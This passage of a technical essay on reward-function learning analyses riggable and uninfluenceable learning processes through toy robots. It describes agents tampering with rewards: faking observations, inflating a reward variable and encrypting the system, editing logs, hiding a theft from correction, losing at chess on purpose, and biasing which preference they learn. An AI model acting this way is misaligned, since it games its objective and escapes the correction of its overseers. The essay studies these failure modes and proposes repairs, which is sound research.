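Everitt and colleagues analyse a case closer to the pizza log, in which the reward function stays the same and only its input is false. In a version of their world of rocks and diamonds, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on the diamonds visible in the goal area. Stepping on a certain square adds a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to the camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then visiting the goal area. The fakes affect present observations,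 but an agent that puts a false entry in a log of past work exploits the same weakness.

An agent can also interfere with the delivery of its reward directly, without manipulating the learning process or the records of past rewards. In another of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical cases, a program that looks after a computer system notices a variable in memory that matches its own reward. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then encrypts the system so that nothing can lower it again.

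Whether an agent has a reason to change past rewards depends on what it maximises. If it calculates V by predicting complete histories and applying ρ and the candidate functions to them, the calculation doesn't use the variable. But if it maximises the reward signal itself, Everitt and Hutter show that any history with the highest signal at every step is optimal, whatever produced the signal. An agent that learns R^ρ by Q-learning receives its reward as a signal, so its designer still has to protect the channel that carries the signal, even after showing that ρ is unriggable.

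Everitt and colleagues point out that adding a tampering penalty to every candidate reward function does not work in general when the agent can replace the reward function, because the original function's penalty no longer applies once another function is in force. A reward function that takes the whole history as input could, in principle, apply such a penalty by detecting an edited log entry and subtracting reward for it.

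The equivalence gives some protection to old records. If the designer computes the final-belief total at the end of the episode, the robot can gain by editing the entry for the pizzas at any time before step T. R^ρ gives reward for the pizzas once, when the robot cooks them, so a later edit to the entry doesn't change that reward. For an unriggable process, the designer can switch to R^ρ without changing which policy is best. Each record of completed work then needs protection only until the reward program has read it.

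### Leaving the past out of the sum

A designer could also remove the incentive for re-scoring by counting only future steps. This works even when ρ is riggable, but only after the work is done. As an earlier section showed, the lever robot still plans to cook and then visit the cooking lever, but once it has cooked, it no longer goes to the lever.

For an unriggable process, leaving out the past makes no difference to behaviour:

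V_future(h_t, π) = V(h_t, π) − Σ_R ρ(R | h_t) × A_R

The subtracted term is the same for every policy, so both values rank the policies in the same order and the inconsistency disappears. Future-only scoring can therefore change what an agent does, or make it abandon its plans, only when ρ is riggable.

An example from Everitt and Hutter gives one reason to keep the past in the sum and let the agent anticipate how later learning will score it. In the example, an agent knows that people object to stealing, but its reward predictor has not learned this yet. If the agent scores its plans with the predictor's current estimates, it may steal until someone corrects it. If it uses the estimates the predictor will eventually reach, it may not start, because it expects the correction.

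This deterrent works only if the correction arrives whatever the agent does. If the agent can hide the theft, it has a reason to, because it then keeps the credit for the stolen goods. The owner robot avoids its owner for the same reason when it is certain the answer will be "wash".

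## Comparing the total reward actually received

When a learning process is unriggable, each policy's expected total reward at the start of the episode is the same under the final-belief rule and the step-by-step rule. The two totals can still differ on a single run. *Reward function learning* illustrates this with a robot that cooks first and asks its owner afterwards. The numbers are missing from the surviving copies of the post, so the figures below are reconstructed from the robot's two reward functions.

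### Cooking before asking

As an earlier section showed, both rules give an expected total of 0.30 when the owner robot cooks on its first move, reaches its owner on its fourth and then stops. Under R^ρ, every run earns exactly 0.30, whatever the owner says.

Under the final-belief rule, a run earns 0.80 if the owner says "cook" and −0.20 if the owner says "wash", so no run earns 0.30.

Now suppose the robot asks first and does whichever job the owner names. Both rules then give 0.75 after "cook" and 0.25 after "wash". They agree because R_c and R_w assign the same reward to everything the robot does before the answer, and its belief doesn't change afterwards.

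The table adds three plans that mix the two orders:

| Plan | Step by step, "cook" | Step by step, "wash" | Final belief, "cook" | Final belief, "wash" | Average under either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, ask, stop | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| Ask, then do the job named | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Cook, ask, wash if told to | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.475 |
| Wash, ask, cook if told to | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.475 |
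| Do both jobs, then ask | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The final-belief total can vary less between runs than the step-by-step total, even though it includes the surprise about past work. In the fourth plan, the final-belief totals are 0.35 apart, while the step-by-step totals are 0.85 apart. Which run earns more can also depend on the rule. In the third plan, the robot earns more on the "wash" run under the step-by-step rule and more on the "cook" run under the final-belief rule.

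### A formula for the gap

Define the gap on a run as the final-belief total minus the step-by-step total. The two rules score the same steps with the same candidates, and only the weights differ:

Gap = Σ_k Σ_R [ρ(R | h_T) − ρ(R | h_k)] × R(h_k), with k running from 1 to T

The bracket is the whole change in belief between step k and the end of the episode. We can break it into the changes at single steps:

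Δ_j(R) = ρ(R | h_j) − ρ(R | h_{j−1})

The reward for step k is then multiplied by every later change, which means that the change at step j multiplies all the reward from before step j. Write A_R(h_j) for the total that R gives to the first j steps. Collecting the terms by change instead of by reward gives

Gap = Σ_j Σ_R Δ_j(R) × A_R(h_{j−1}), with j running from 2 to T

So each change of belief multiplies the reward already collected under each candidate, and the gap is the sum of these products. (It is also C(h_T), the constant from the equivalence theorem, taken at the end of the episode.)

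The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0, and any reward that all the candidates pay equally cancels. That removes the robot's time penalties. With only R_c and R_w, let q_j be the probability of R_c after step j, and let L_j be the lead of R_c, meaning how much more R_c than R_w has paid so far. Then

Gap = Σ_j (q_j − q_{j−1}) × L_{j−1}

When the robot cooks, R_c leads by 1. The answer at step 4 moves q from 1/2 to either 1 or 0, so the gap is +0.50 or −0.50. Adding this to 0.30 gives 0.80 or −0.20, as before. If the robot has washed instead, the lead is −0.5, and the answer "cook" lowers the total by 0.25. The fourth plan therefore has the narrower spread under the final-belief rule, because when the answer gives the robot more work to do, the robot also loses credit for the washing.

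The argument so far uses only algebra, so it also holds for riggable processes. For example, in the lever robot's nine-turn tour, the robot selects R_c, cooks, selects R_w and washes. The first lever changes the belief while the lead is still 0, so it adds nothing to the gap. The second lever moves q from 1 to 0 when the lead is 1, so the gap is −1. The tour's total reward is 1.05 if each step is scored by the belief at that step, and 0.05 if every step is scored by the final belief.

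### Its mean and variance

The totals A_R(h_{j−1}) are known before step j. If ρ is unriggable, the expected value of Δ_j(R) at that point is zero for every candidate R, whatever action the agent takes. Every product in the sum therefore has an expected value of zero, and so does the gap.

The lead is like a stake on a fair bet. The agent sets the stake by working before it asks and decides whether the bet takes place, but it can't change the odds.

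To get the variance, write X_j for the contribution of step j:

X_j = Σ_R Δ_j(R) × A_R(h_{j−1})

Squaring the gap produces the squares X_j² and the cross products X_i × X_j with i < j. By the time step j comes, X_i is a known number, while X_j still averages zero. The cross products therefore average zero as well, which leaves

Var(Gap) = Σ_j E[ X_j² ]

With two candidates, this is

Var(Gap) = Σ_j E[ (q_j − q_{j−1})² × L_{j−1}² ]

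For "cook, ask, stop", only step 4 contributes. Its value is (1/2)² × 1² = 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5.

The standard deviation of the gap also has a simple upper limit. The expected squares of the belief changes add up to the variance of the final belief, which can't exceed q_0 × (1 − q_0). So if the lead never grows beyond M in either direction, the standard deviation is at most M × √(q_0 × (1 − q_0)), or M/2 from even odds. The pizza example reaches this limit, and so does the kitchen that keeps refilling, from the discussion of past rewards. After a hundred pairs of pizzas the lead is 100, and the owner's answer moves the total by 50 in one direction or the other. The expected total is unaffected, however large the lead becomes.

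### When the gap disappears on every run

A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero. For an unriggable process, the two totals therefore agree on every run exactly when X_j is zero at every step the agent could reach. With two candidate reward functions, this means the belief can change only when both have given the same total reward so far.

An agent meets this condition if it gets its answer before starting work or if its belief never changes. The career-seekers that Armstrong and colleagues simulated also meet it, because the banker and doctor functions disagree only about the last step. The condition can also hold by coincidence. If the mud were worth as much as the pizzas, a robot that did both jobs and then asked would have a lead of 0, and the answer would change nothing. In the actual kitchen, the lead after both jobs is 0.5, which explains the totals of 0.70 and 0.20 in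 the last row of the table.

With more candidates, the belief can keep changing as long as the products sum to zero at each step. For example, probability can shift freely between two functions that have given the same total reward so far, even if a third has given much more.

When the two parents answered independently, the simulated agent asked its father and then earned a total of either 9.7 or 0.7. Both rules give the same total on each run, so there is no gap between them, but the total still varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of 4.5.

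### Why an attitude to risk breaks the equivalence

The theorem compares averages, so it covers agents that care only about averages. The usual result for belief-averaged rewards in partially observable problems has the same restriction. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (2022), for instance, states that result for expected total rewards.

The third and fourth plans in the table show how much can change. Both average 0.475 under both rules, so an agent that maximises the average has no preference between them. Suppose they are the only plans available and the agent dislikes risk. If it cares about the final-belief total, it will wash first, because 0.65 or 0.30 is safer than 0.80 or 0.15. If it cares about the step-by-step total, it will cook first, because 0.30 or 0.65 is safer than 0.90 or 0.05. In each comparison the rejected plan has the same average and more extreme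 outcomes, so any risk-averse agent makes the same choice, however mild its aversion. (The original kitchen hides this disagreement, since doing both jobs without asking gives a certain 0.60 under either rule.)

To see how much a spread matters, we can use the certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that an agent values as highly as a gamble. Bäuerle and Rieder (2015), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, give a standard approximation:

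certainty equivalent ≈ mean − ½ × a × variance

Here *a* = −U″/U′ measures risk aversion, where U is the utility the agent assigns to a total. Bäuerle and Rieder minimise costs, so the direction of risk aversion is reversed in their paper, but the formula is the same.

With a = 1, an agent that uses the step-by-step total values "cook, ask, stop" at 0.30, because that total never varies. An agent that uses the final-belief total values it at about 0.30 − ½ × 0.25 = 0.175.

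This undoes the indifference to past rewards shown in the previous section. Suppose the robot has cooked, has no more work to do, and could hear its owner's answer without losing any reward. A robot that maximises V doesn't care whether it hears the answer, but one that dislikes risk and scores itself by its final belief would rather not, and at a = 1 it would give up about 0.12 to avoid hearing it. Although ρ is still unriggable and the agent can't control the mean of the gap, it can control the variance.

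### An agent with a target

Some agents need to reach a threshold rather than a high average. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives the example of a gambler who wants to maximize expected profit while keeping the loss below a set amount with probability 0.9.

Suppose the owner robot gets a payment only if its final-belief total reaches 0.7, and it has just cooked the pizzas. These are its options:

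| Next moves | Possible totals | Expected total | Chance of reaching 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| South, south, wall | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| South, east, east, wall | 0.80 or −0.20 | 0.30 | 1/2 |

The robot walks to its owner, which lowers its expected total by 0.15 compared with stopping and by 0.30 compared with washing the mud. It asks only because the answer might raise the value of its cooking, not to find out which job to do next. If the answer is "wash", cleaning the mud could raise the total only to 0.15, so the robot might as well stop.

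This resembles the lever robot's trip to the cooking lever, except that the owner robot can't predict which way its belief will move, and its average credit for the pizzas stays at 0.45. It gains because the payment rule treats every total below 0.7 as equally bad, so it loses nothing if the gamble fails.

Lowering the target to 0.4 reverses the incentive. The robot already has 0.45, and asking would put that at risk, so it avoids its owner. A designer who sees the robot seek out or avoid its owner therefore can't conclude that ρ is riggable without knowing how the robot values its totals.

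If success depends on the step-by-step total instead, the robot has no reason to make the walk. Once it has cooked under even odds, this total cannot exceed 0.65, so a robot with a target of 0.7 has to ask before it cooks. It can ask first, or wash and then ask, and either way it succeeds if the owner says "cook".

Using R^ρ for the target thus removes the incentive to gamble on past credit. The drawback is that after the robot cooks, the step-by-step total is 0.30 whether or not the owner wanted the floor cleaned instead. This makes it the wrong total to be cautious about if the designer wanted caution to keep the robot from doing the wrong job.

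### Where recent planners apply caution

Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, make a closely related criticism of planners that cannot see their whole situation. Averaging a cost over the agent's belief can conceal a dangerous situation that has substantial probability. They measure risk by conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average over the worst fraction α of the outcomes, and they distinguish three places to apply it:

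- to the total return of the episode;
- to the next belief, so that the agent plans for unfavourable news;
- to the immediate cost under the current belief, so that the agent judges each step by the worst situations it might be in now.

The third is their own proposal. Both alternatives, as they write them, average the immediate cost over the belief first, just as R^ρ does.

Their paper concerns hidden situations in general, but the owner's wish can be the hidden part. With α = 1/2, the owner robot's plans then have these values:

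| Where caution applies | Cook, ask, stop | Ask, then do the job named | Both jobs, no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Next belief | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Current belief, at each step | −0.20 | 0.50 | −0.15 |

The first two rows use averaged rewards, so they show no risk in cooking before asking. The third row gives −0.20, which is also the worst final-belief total for that plan.

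The third method makes the robot ask before it does anything else. Asking first gives 0.75 if R_c is correct and 0.25 if R_w is correct, whereas doing both jobs directly gives 0.85 and 0.35. The robot loses 0.10 whichever function is correct, so it sacrifices reward with certainty even though its learning process is unriggable. The proof that unriggability prevents this covers only agents that maximise the expected total. The loss arises because the method picks the worst function separately at each step. It scores the cooking as if the owner wanted washing and the washing as if the owner wanted cooking, which cannot both be true.

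The method still has practical advantages. Its cautious reward depends only on the current belief and action, so a designer can use it with any planner that maximises an expected total. Pariente and Indelman prove that the error from sampling future beliefs does not grow as the agent becomes more cautious. If the agent instead applies caution to the next belief, the known error bounds grow by a factor of 1/α at each step of the plan and soon become useless.

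*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that infers a probability distribution over rewards from demonstrations. In one experiment, a tile of unknown reward lies on the short route to a goal. An agent that plans with the average reward crosses the tile, because the short route's estimated value is 8.0 and the longer route's is 5.2. If the agent plans with the average minus two standard deviations, the short route's value falls to 2.7 and the agent takes the longer route. This agent cannot resolve the uncertainty by asking, so its caution affects only its route, whereas the owner robot's caution also affects whether and when it asks.

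Caution can also fade as an agent learns. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, make the agent hedge against a range of possible environments that shrinks as its belief becomes more certain. In their worked example, the agent holds back until it is confident and then switches to the efficient action. They study unknown dynamics (how the world responds to actions) rather than unknown rewards. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers both. There, the agent keeps updating a distribution over the reward model and measures risk with CVaR.

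### What a cautious agent has to remember

To maximise an expected total, the owner robot needs to know only its position, which jobs remain and its current belief. An agent with a target needs to know more, because its best action can also depend on what happened in earlier turns. Suppose two robots stand in the centre with the pizzas cooked and the belief at 1/2, but one of them has spent four extra turns wandering. The direct robot can still reach 0.80 if its owner says "cook". The other can reach only 0.60, so it has no reason to ask if the target is 0.7. The two robots therefore have different best actions, even though everything a risk-neutral agent needs to know is the same for both.

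Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer (2018) explain why in *Multivariate Utility Optimization*. The belief is enough for a risk-neutral agent because expectation is linear, so the agent can separate present costs from future ones. An agent that maximises the expected utility of a total also needs the total so far, even if nothing is hidden. The paper handles problems with several running costs by tracking each accumulated cost separately. If the owner robot has a target for its final-belief total, it likewise needs a running total under R_c and another under R_w.

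*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) takes a similar approach for a single reward function. It adds a running record of past rewards, called the stock, to the agent's state, which lets the method solve problems it otherwise could not.

Bäuerle and Rieder consider an agent that can't observe its own costs because they depend on something hidden. The agent tracks the joint probabilities of the hidden fact and the total so far. After cooking, the owner robot would assign probability 1/2 each to "the owner wants cooking, and the total is 0.95" and "the owner wants washing, and the total is −0.05". Such an agent can't avoid risk by not asking, because its total depends on what the owner actually wants. The next section discusses this third total.

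### Judging an agent from one run

When the owner robot cooks, asks and stops, its final-belief total is either 0.80 or −0.20, and neither is close to the plan's expected value. A total of −0.20 may mean that the robot planned badly, or only that it got an unfavorable answer, and one run isn't enough to tell which. Even after 100 runs, the average has a standard error of 0.05.

An evaluator can often get a less noisy estimate of a plan's value by subtracting a fixed multiple of the gap from the final-belief total. The gap has a mean of zero, so this doesn't change the expected value. Subtracting the whole gap gives the step-by-step total, which for this plan is 0.30 every time. For "cook, ask, wash if told to", subtracting 0.65 of the gap gives 0.475 on both kinds of run, so a single run is enough to find the plan's value. Statisticians call this correction a control variate. It is valid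 only if ρ is unriggable for the actual frequencies of the answers.

The average gap can be used to check that condition. For a lever robot that cooks and then visits the cooking lever, the gap is 0.50 on every run, so a few runs are enough to show that the condition fails. If the owner says "cook" six times in ten while ρ starts at 1/2, the gap after cooking and asking averages 0.10, and it takes about 100 runs for that average to be two standard errors above zero. An average near zero is weaker evidence that the condition holds, because it covers only the policy the agent was following.

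The published curves for the career-seekers do not show how much the agent's total reward varies from one episode to the next. Armstrong and colleagues plot a band of one standard deviation around each estimated value, but this band shows how much the estimates varied over 1,000 repetitions of the training.

### Reading a log of credited rewards

A training log usually records each reward as the agent received it. For "cook, ask, stop", the logged rewards are the same whether the run ended with "cook" or "wash". For "cook, ask, wash if told to", sorting the runs by logged reward puts every "wash" run first, although those runs are worse when judged by the final belief. A new agent trained to imitate the highest-scoring runs will therefore learn mainly from the runs in which cooking turned out to be the wrong job.

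The logged numbers can't be corrected afterwards without more information. A logged 0.45 could be the average of 0.95 and −0.05, or the reward for washing after the owner has asked for it. The designer should therefore log the belief and the reward under every candidate at each step. Anyone can then compute both totals and use the gap formula to find which change of belief caused the difference.

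## Finding and removing the influence that remains

An unriggable learning process fixes the average of what the agent will learn about its reward function, but some agents can exploit the fact that it leaves open which reward function they get in which circumstances.

### Losing at chess on purpose

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides which side it plays. On heads it plays white, and its reward function is R_white, which pays 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails it plays black, and its reward function is R_black = 1 − R_white. Before the toss, the agent may choose to invert its reward, which swaps the two reward functions but leaves the sides as they were:

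| Coin | Side played | Reward function if left alone | Reward function if inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | White | R_white | R_black |
| Tails | Black | R_black | R_white |

R_white and R_black each end up correct with probability 1/2 whether or not the agent inverts, so the process is unriggable. But after inverting, the agent gets its reward when the other side wins. (R_black also gives the reward for a draw.) Losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Suppose the agent gets its point in 50% of games when it plays to win and in 95% when it plays to lose. Its final-belief value is then 0.50 if it doesn't invert and 0.95 if it does, so it inverts and loses on purpose.

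The equivalence theorem still holds here. The agent behaves exactly like one with a fixed reward function that rewards winning if the agent left its reward alone and losing if the agent inverted it. Although this function is well defined, no one who wanted an agent to play chess well would have written it.

The backward test misses the problem because it considers the probability of each reward function separately. Inverting doesn't change those probabilities, but it changes which reward function goes with which side. Rohin Shah illustrates the general point in the Alignment Newsletter with a student who has to find out from her teacher when a project is due. Even if she can't make late deadlines more likely overall, she may be able to manipulate the teacher into setting early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard ones.

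### Choosing whom to ask

An agent can also gain by changing the source of its answer. In the example of the child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, the process is unriggable if all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. The child can't make the easier career more likely, but can ask whichever parent is nearer. When the parents disagree, that choice determines the child's career.

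This matters if one parent's answer is worth more than the other's, but it is harmless if the designer doesn't care which parent the child asks. In Armstrong's kitchen version, an adult stands in the far east square and an infant, who answers at random, sits in the west square. The robot accepts the first answer it hears. The infant is one square closer, so asking the infant and then doing the job named is worth 0.60, while asking the adult is worth 0.50. On the map from *Reward function learning: the value function*, doing both jobs without asking is also worth 0.60, so the robot gains nothing by asking the infant. If it had time for only one job, though, asking the infant would be its best plan. Judged by what the adult wants, that plan is worth 0.225 on average, half of what the robot would get by just cooking.

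*Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes an agent that can either wait for a human to confirm which of two reward functions is correct or choose one at random itself. If the human is equally likely to confirm either one, a fair coin toss gives the same probabilities as waiting. The agent therefore has a reason to toss a coin and start work sooner if the human is slow.

### Learning facts about the environment

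To rule out these tricks, Armstrong and colleagues define a stronger condition. An environment, written μ, describes how the world responds to the agent by giving the probability of each observation after every history and action. The agent has a list of possible environments and a probability for each. The owner robot's list has two environments, one where the owner wants cooking and one where the owner wants washing.

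A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if there are fixed probabilities η(R | μ), one set for each environment, such that after every complete history

ρ(R | h_T) = Σ_μ P(μ | h_T) × η(R | μ)

Here η(R | μ) is the probability that R is correct if the agent is in environment μ. The agent's history affects ρ only as evidence about which environment it is in. Its actions can determine how much evidence it gets, but they can't change the environment it started in, so they can't change which reward function is correct.

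Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the proof is short. The agent updates its probabilities for the environments by Bayes' rule, so their expected value later on equals their value now, whatever the policy:

E[ ρ(R | h_T) | h_t, π ] = Σ_μ E[ P(μ | h_T) | h_t, π ] × η(R | μ) = Σ_μ P(μ | h_t) × η(R | μ)

π does not appear on the right, which is what unriggability requires.

The owner robot's process is uninfluenceable. If η gives R_c probability 1 in the environment where the owner wants cooking and 0 in the other, the formula reproduces ρ before and after the answer. The child's process is also uninfluenceable if the parents are certain to agree, because only two environments are then possible and asking either parent reveals which one is real.

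The lever robot's process fails. Nothing in its world is hidden, so its list has a single environment. The formula would therefore give R_c the same probability after every complete history, but the levers make that probability 0, 1/2 or 1. The chess agent fails for a similar reason. Seeing heads provides the same information about the coin whether or not the agent inverted, yet the reward functions differ.

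### Why the independent parents fail

The case of the child with two independent parents needs a slightly longer argument. Call the banker function R_B and the doctor function R_D. As before, BD is the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Suppose a suitable η exists, and write x_BD for η(R_B | BD), and similarly for the other three worlds.

If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", BB and BD are equally likely, and R_B is certain. The average of x_BB and x_BD must therefore be 1. Neither can exceed 1, so x_BD = 1.

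If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", BD and DD are equally likely and R_B has probability 0, so the average of x_BD and x_DD must be 0. Since neither can be negative, x_BD = 0. This contradicts the first result, so no such η exists and the process is influenceable.

In the world BD, then, there is no fact about the correct career for the child to discover. The child's question creates the answer.

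The same method works as a general test. Each complete history gives one linear equation for each candidate, with the numbers η(R | μ) as the unknowns. These must lie between 0 and 1, and must add up to 1 in each environment. A designer can hand the equations and limits to a linear programming solver, which either finds a suitable η or reports that there is none. For the independent parents, the equations for R_B are

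- x_BB + x_BD = 2 (the mother says "banker");
- x_DB + x_DD = 0 (the mother says "doctor");
- x_BB + x_DB = 2 (the father says "banker");
- x_BD + x_DD = 0 (the father says "doctor").

They do have solutions, such as x_BB = 3/2, x_BD = x_DB = 1/2 and x_DD = −1/2, but 3/2 and −1/2 are not probabilities.

### Theorem 4

Armstrong and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the coefficients 3/2 and −1/2 into the reward functions. Neither number can be a probability, but 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D is a valid reward function because it assigns a number to every complete history. A new η can give it probability 1 in the world BB.

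Their Theorem 4 says that this always works. For any unriggable process ρ, there is another process ρ′, with its own list of environments and prior, such that

- the agent's probability for each next observation is the same as before;
- the expected reward function after every complete history is the same as before;
- ρ′ is uninfluenceable.

For the two parents, the child's initial average is 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D. Hearing "banker" from either parent adds 1/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D, which gives R_B. Hearing "doctor" subtracts the same amount, which gives R_D. In each world, ρ′ is the initial average plus the changes for both parents' answers, including the answer the child won't hear. In BB both answers are "banker", so ρ′ is 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D. In BD and DB the changes cancel, leaving the initial average.

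In the one-question version of the example, R_B always pays 10 and R_D always pays 1, so the new reward functions give these totals:

| World | Reward function under ρ′ | Total |
|---|---|---|
| BB | 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D | 14.5 |
| BD or DB | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D | 5.5 |
| DD | 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B | −3.5 |

A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" is in BB or BD with equal probability. Its expected total is (14.5 + 5.5)/2 = 10, the same as under R_B. If she says "doctor", the expected total is (5.5 − 3.5)/2 = 1, the same as under R_D. The father's unheard answer is equally likely to raise or lower the total by 4.5, so its effect averages to zero. The general proof shows that the same holds for every action the agent could have taken but didn't, because ρ is unriggable. The solution is not unique. A reward of 2R_B in BB, 2R_D in DD and zero in the other two worlds works equally well.

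Theorem 4 gives an influenceable process a second description in which it counts as learning a fact, but the theorem doesn't remove any influence. The expected reward function after every complete history is the same under both descriptions, so V and the best policy are also the same, and the child still asks the nearer parent.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a more intuitive version, in which a ghost has its own view of the child's career. The ghost waits until the child has chosen a parent, then possesses that parent and gives its own answer. There are now only two environments, depending on what the ghost wants, and η needs no odd reward functions. The child still sees the same answers with the same probabilities, but both parents' answers now have the same cause. If the child finds the ghost's diary, the expected answer changes equally for both parents, so the process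 stays unriggable. With two independent parents, as an earlier section showed, finding the mother's diary makes the process riggable. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* concludes that a process is uninfluenceable if it stays unriggable when extra information of this kind is added.

### Environments that could not exist

The ghost isn't meant seriously, but the theorem sometimes needs environments like that. In another variant of the career example, the parents write down their answers before the child picks a parent, and the child then sees both answers. If the mother wrote "banker" and the father wrote "doctor", the child knows it is in BD whichever parent it picked, yet it becomes a banker if it picked the mother and a doctor if it picked the father. So no reward function can be correct for BD itself, even one with odd weights.

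Armstrong and colleagues fix this by adding twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. Each of the sixteen environments then has probability 1/16. The impossible ones balance out, so the child's expectations about what it will see don't change.

The same change can be made to the chess example. Suppose a ghost picks R_white or R_black at even odds, waits to see whether the agent inverts, and makes the coin land so that the agent receives the chosen function. The coin still lands heads half the time. The agent can't affect the ghost's choice, so the process is now uninfluenceable, but the agent still inverts and loses on purpose. Shah similarly wrote that the student's matching of deadlines to projects would probably satisfy uninfluenceability too, depending on the exact formalisation.

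So a designer who wants uninfluenceability to rule out the chess trick has to restrict the list to environments that could exist. The process fails the test if the coin is ordinary and lands the same way whether or not the agent inverts. A reader commenting under *Learning and manipulating learning* raised a related worry that, if people's answers are plainly open to influence, a prior under which they are not may rest on strange assumptions about the world and lead to unsafe or very inefficient results. The reader suggested looking for useful constraints on the actual environment first, and only then for constraints on the learning process.

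### Learning what a default policy would have learned

Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to introduce a repair that works for any learning process, riggable or not. If an agent is told to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, its learning process is uninfluenceable. If it is told to maximise whatever function the envelope will contain in an hour, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the contents itself. In the repaired version, the agent is told to maximise the function that the envelope *would* have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from that message about what somebody else would have written.

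In general, the designer chooses a default policy π_0 and defines

η_0(R | μ) = E[ ρ(R | h_T) | π_0, μ ]

This is the average probability that the original process would have assigned to R if the agent had followed π_0 in environment μ. The agent then uses η_0 in the formula for an uninfluenceable process. It has to work out, from whatever it observes, what following π_0 would have taught it, but it doesn't have to follow π_0.

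For the chess agent, we can choose a π_0 that leaves the reward alone. Heads then means R_white and tails means R_black, whatever the agent does before the toss, so inverting the reward achieves nothing and the agent plays to win. For a robot that already knows its owner will say "cook", we can choose a π_0 that walks to the owner. R_c then has probability 1 from the start, so the robot cooks and stops, for a reward of 0.95, without the pointless trip it made under the original rule.

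The repair depends heavily on the choice of π_0. If π_0 inverts the chess reward, the repaired agent plays to lose. If π_0 does nothing, as in the envelope example, the owner robot would never have heard an answer under π_0, so its belief stays at 1/2 and it does both jobs. Doing nothing is therefore a good default only when people supply the information without the agent having to ask. The repaired lever robot learns nothing, whichever default policy is used. Its world has only one environment, so each π_0 gives a fixed mixture of R_c and R_w. The result is R_c alone if π_0 visits the cooking lever last, and an even mixture if π_0 avoids both levers.

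The repair also loses information. Suppose π_0 goes straight to the owner, but the robot cooks first, burns the pizzas, and then hears "wash". The owner may have wanted washing all along, or may be reacting to the smoke. The repaired robot may use the answer only as evidence of what the owner would have said two steps into the episode. To do that well, it needs an accurate model of how its own behaviour affects the owner, and it has to ignore a genuine change of mind. Armstrong and colleagues accept that unriggable and uninfluenceable processes require the designer to decide a great deal in advance, since a process that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. Someone also has to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine to use, a problem they leave outside the scope of the paper.

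Shah would rather correct the update rule. In his example, a robot infers that Alice likes apples if she eats an apple, and bananas if she eats a banana. Apples are easier for the robot to grasp, so it throws away the bananas, watches her eat an apple, and concludes that she likes apples. He argues that this happens because the robot's behaviour is trained but the update rule is not, so the robot learns to exploit the rule. A correct update would account for Alice having nothing else to eat and leave the odds unchanged. In terms of η, the fact to learn is Alice's preference, and the robot's interference is part of the evidence. This approach needs no default policy, but it relies just as much on an accurate model of the person. Shah adds that bad things can happen if the prior or the update rule is wrong.

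### Adding compensating reward functions

The other repair leaves the learning process in place and changes the reward functions it returns. Again the designer chooses a default policy. For each action a that the agent could take after a history h, let

K(h, a) = (expected reward function under the default policy) − (expected reward function after a)

K is a difference between two reward functions, so it assigns a number to every complete history. If the agent takes a, the designer adds K(h, a) to whichever reward function the agent learns. The expected reward function after a then equals the expected reward function under the default. Making this correction at each step in order, from the start of the episode, makes the whole process unriggable.

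The lever robot shows what the compensation does. Let the default policy avoid the levers, so that the expected reward function is an even mixture of R_c and R_w. Visiting the cooking lever changes it to R_c, so

K = (1/2 R_c + 1/2 R_w) − R_c = 1/2 R_w − 1/2 R_c

Cooking and then visiting the cooking lever earns 0.80 under R_c and −0.20 under R_w, so K is −0.50. This exactly cancels the extra credit the robot would have gained for its pizzas, and the plan is now worth 0.30. The robot does both jobs without using the levers.

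The price is that the agent may end up with a reward function outside the range of the original candidates. In an example from the paper's appendix, one action makes a function R certain, while another lets a fair observation decide between R and R′. In kitchen terms, the robot can either push a lever that makes R_c certain or ask an owner who is equally likely to want either job. Take the lever as the default. The expected reward function after asking is 1/2 R_c + 1/2 R_w, so K = 1/2 R_c − 1/2 R_w, and the two answers now have these results:

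| Answer | Original reward function | After compensation |
|---|---|---|
| "Cook" | R_c | 3/2 R_c − 1/2 R_w |
| "Wash" | R_w | 1/2 R_c + 1/2 R_w |

They average to R_c, as required. But if the owner says "cook", the robot now loses 0.25 for washing the mud. If R_w also subtracted reward for new mud, the robot would gain by making some. If the owner says "wash", the robot still prefers cooking, because it earns 0.50 for the pizzas and 0.25 for washing the mud.

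A better default can avoid this. Suppose the owner says "cook" with probability 0.6, while ρ stays at 1/2 until the robot asks. If not asking is the default, the answer "wash" leads to 1.1 R_w − 0.1 R_c, which penalises cooking. If asking is the default, "cook" leads to R_c and "wash" to R_w, both unchanged, and a robot that never asks gets 0.6 R_c + 0.4 R_w. Making asking the default gives the same correction as starting ρ at 0.6.

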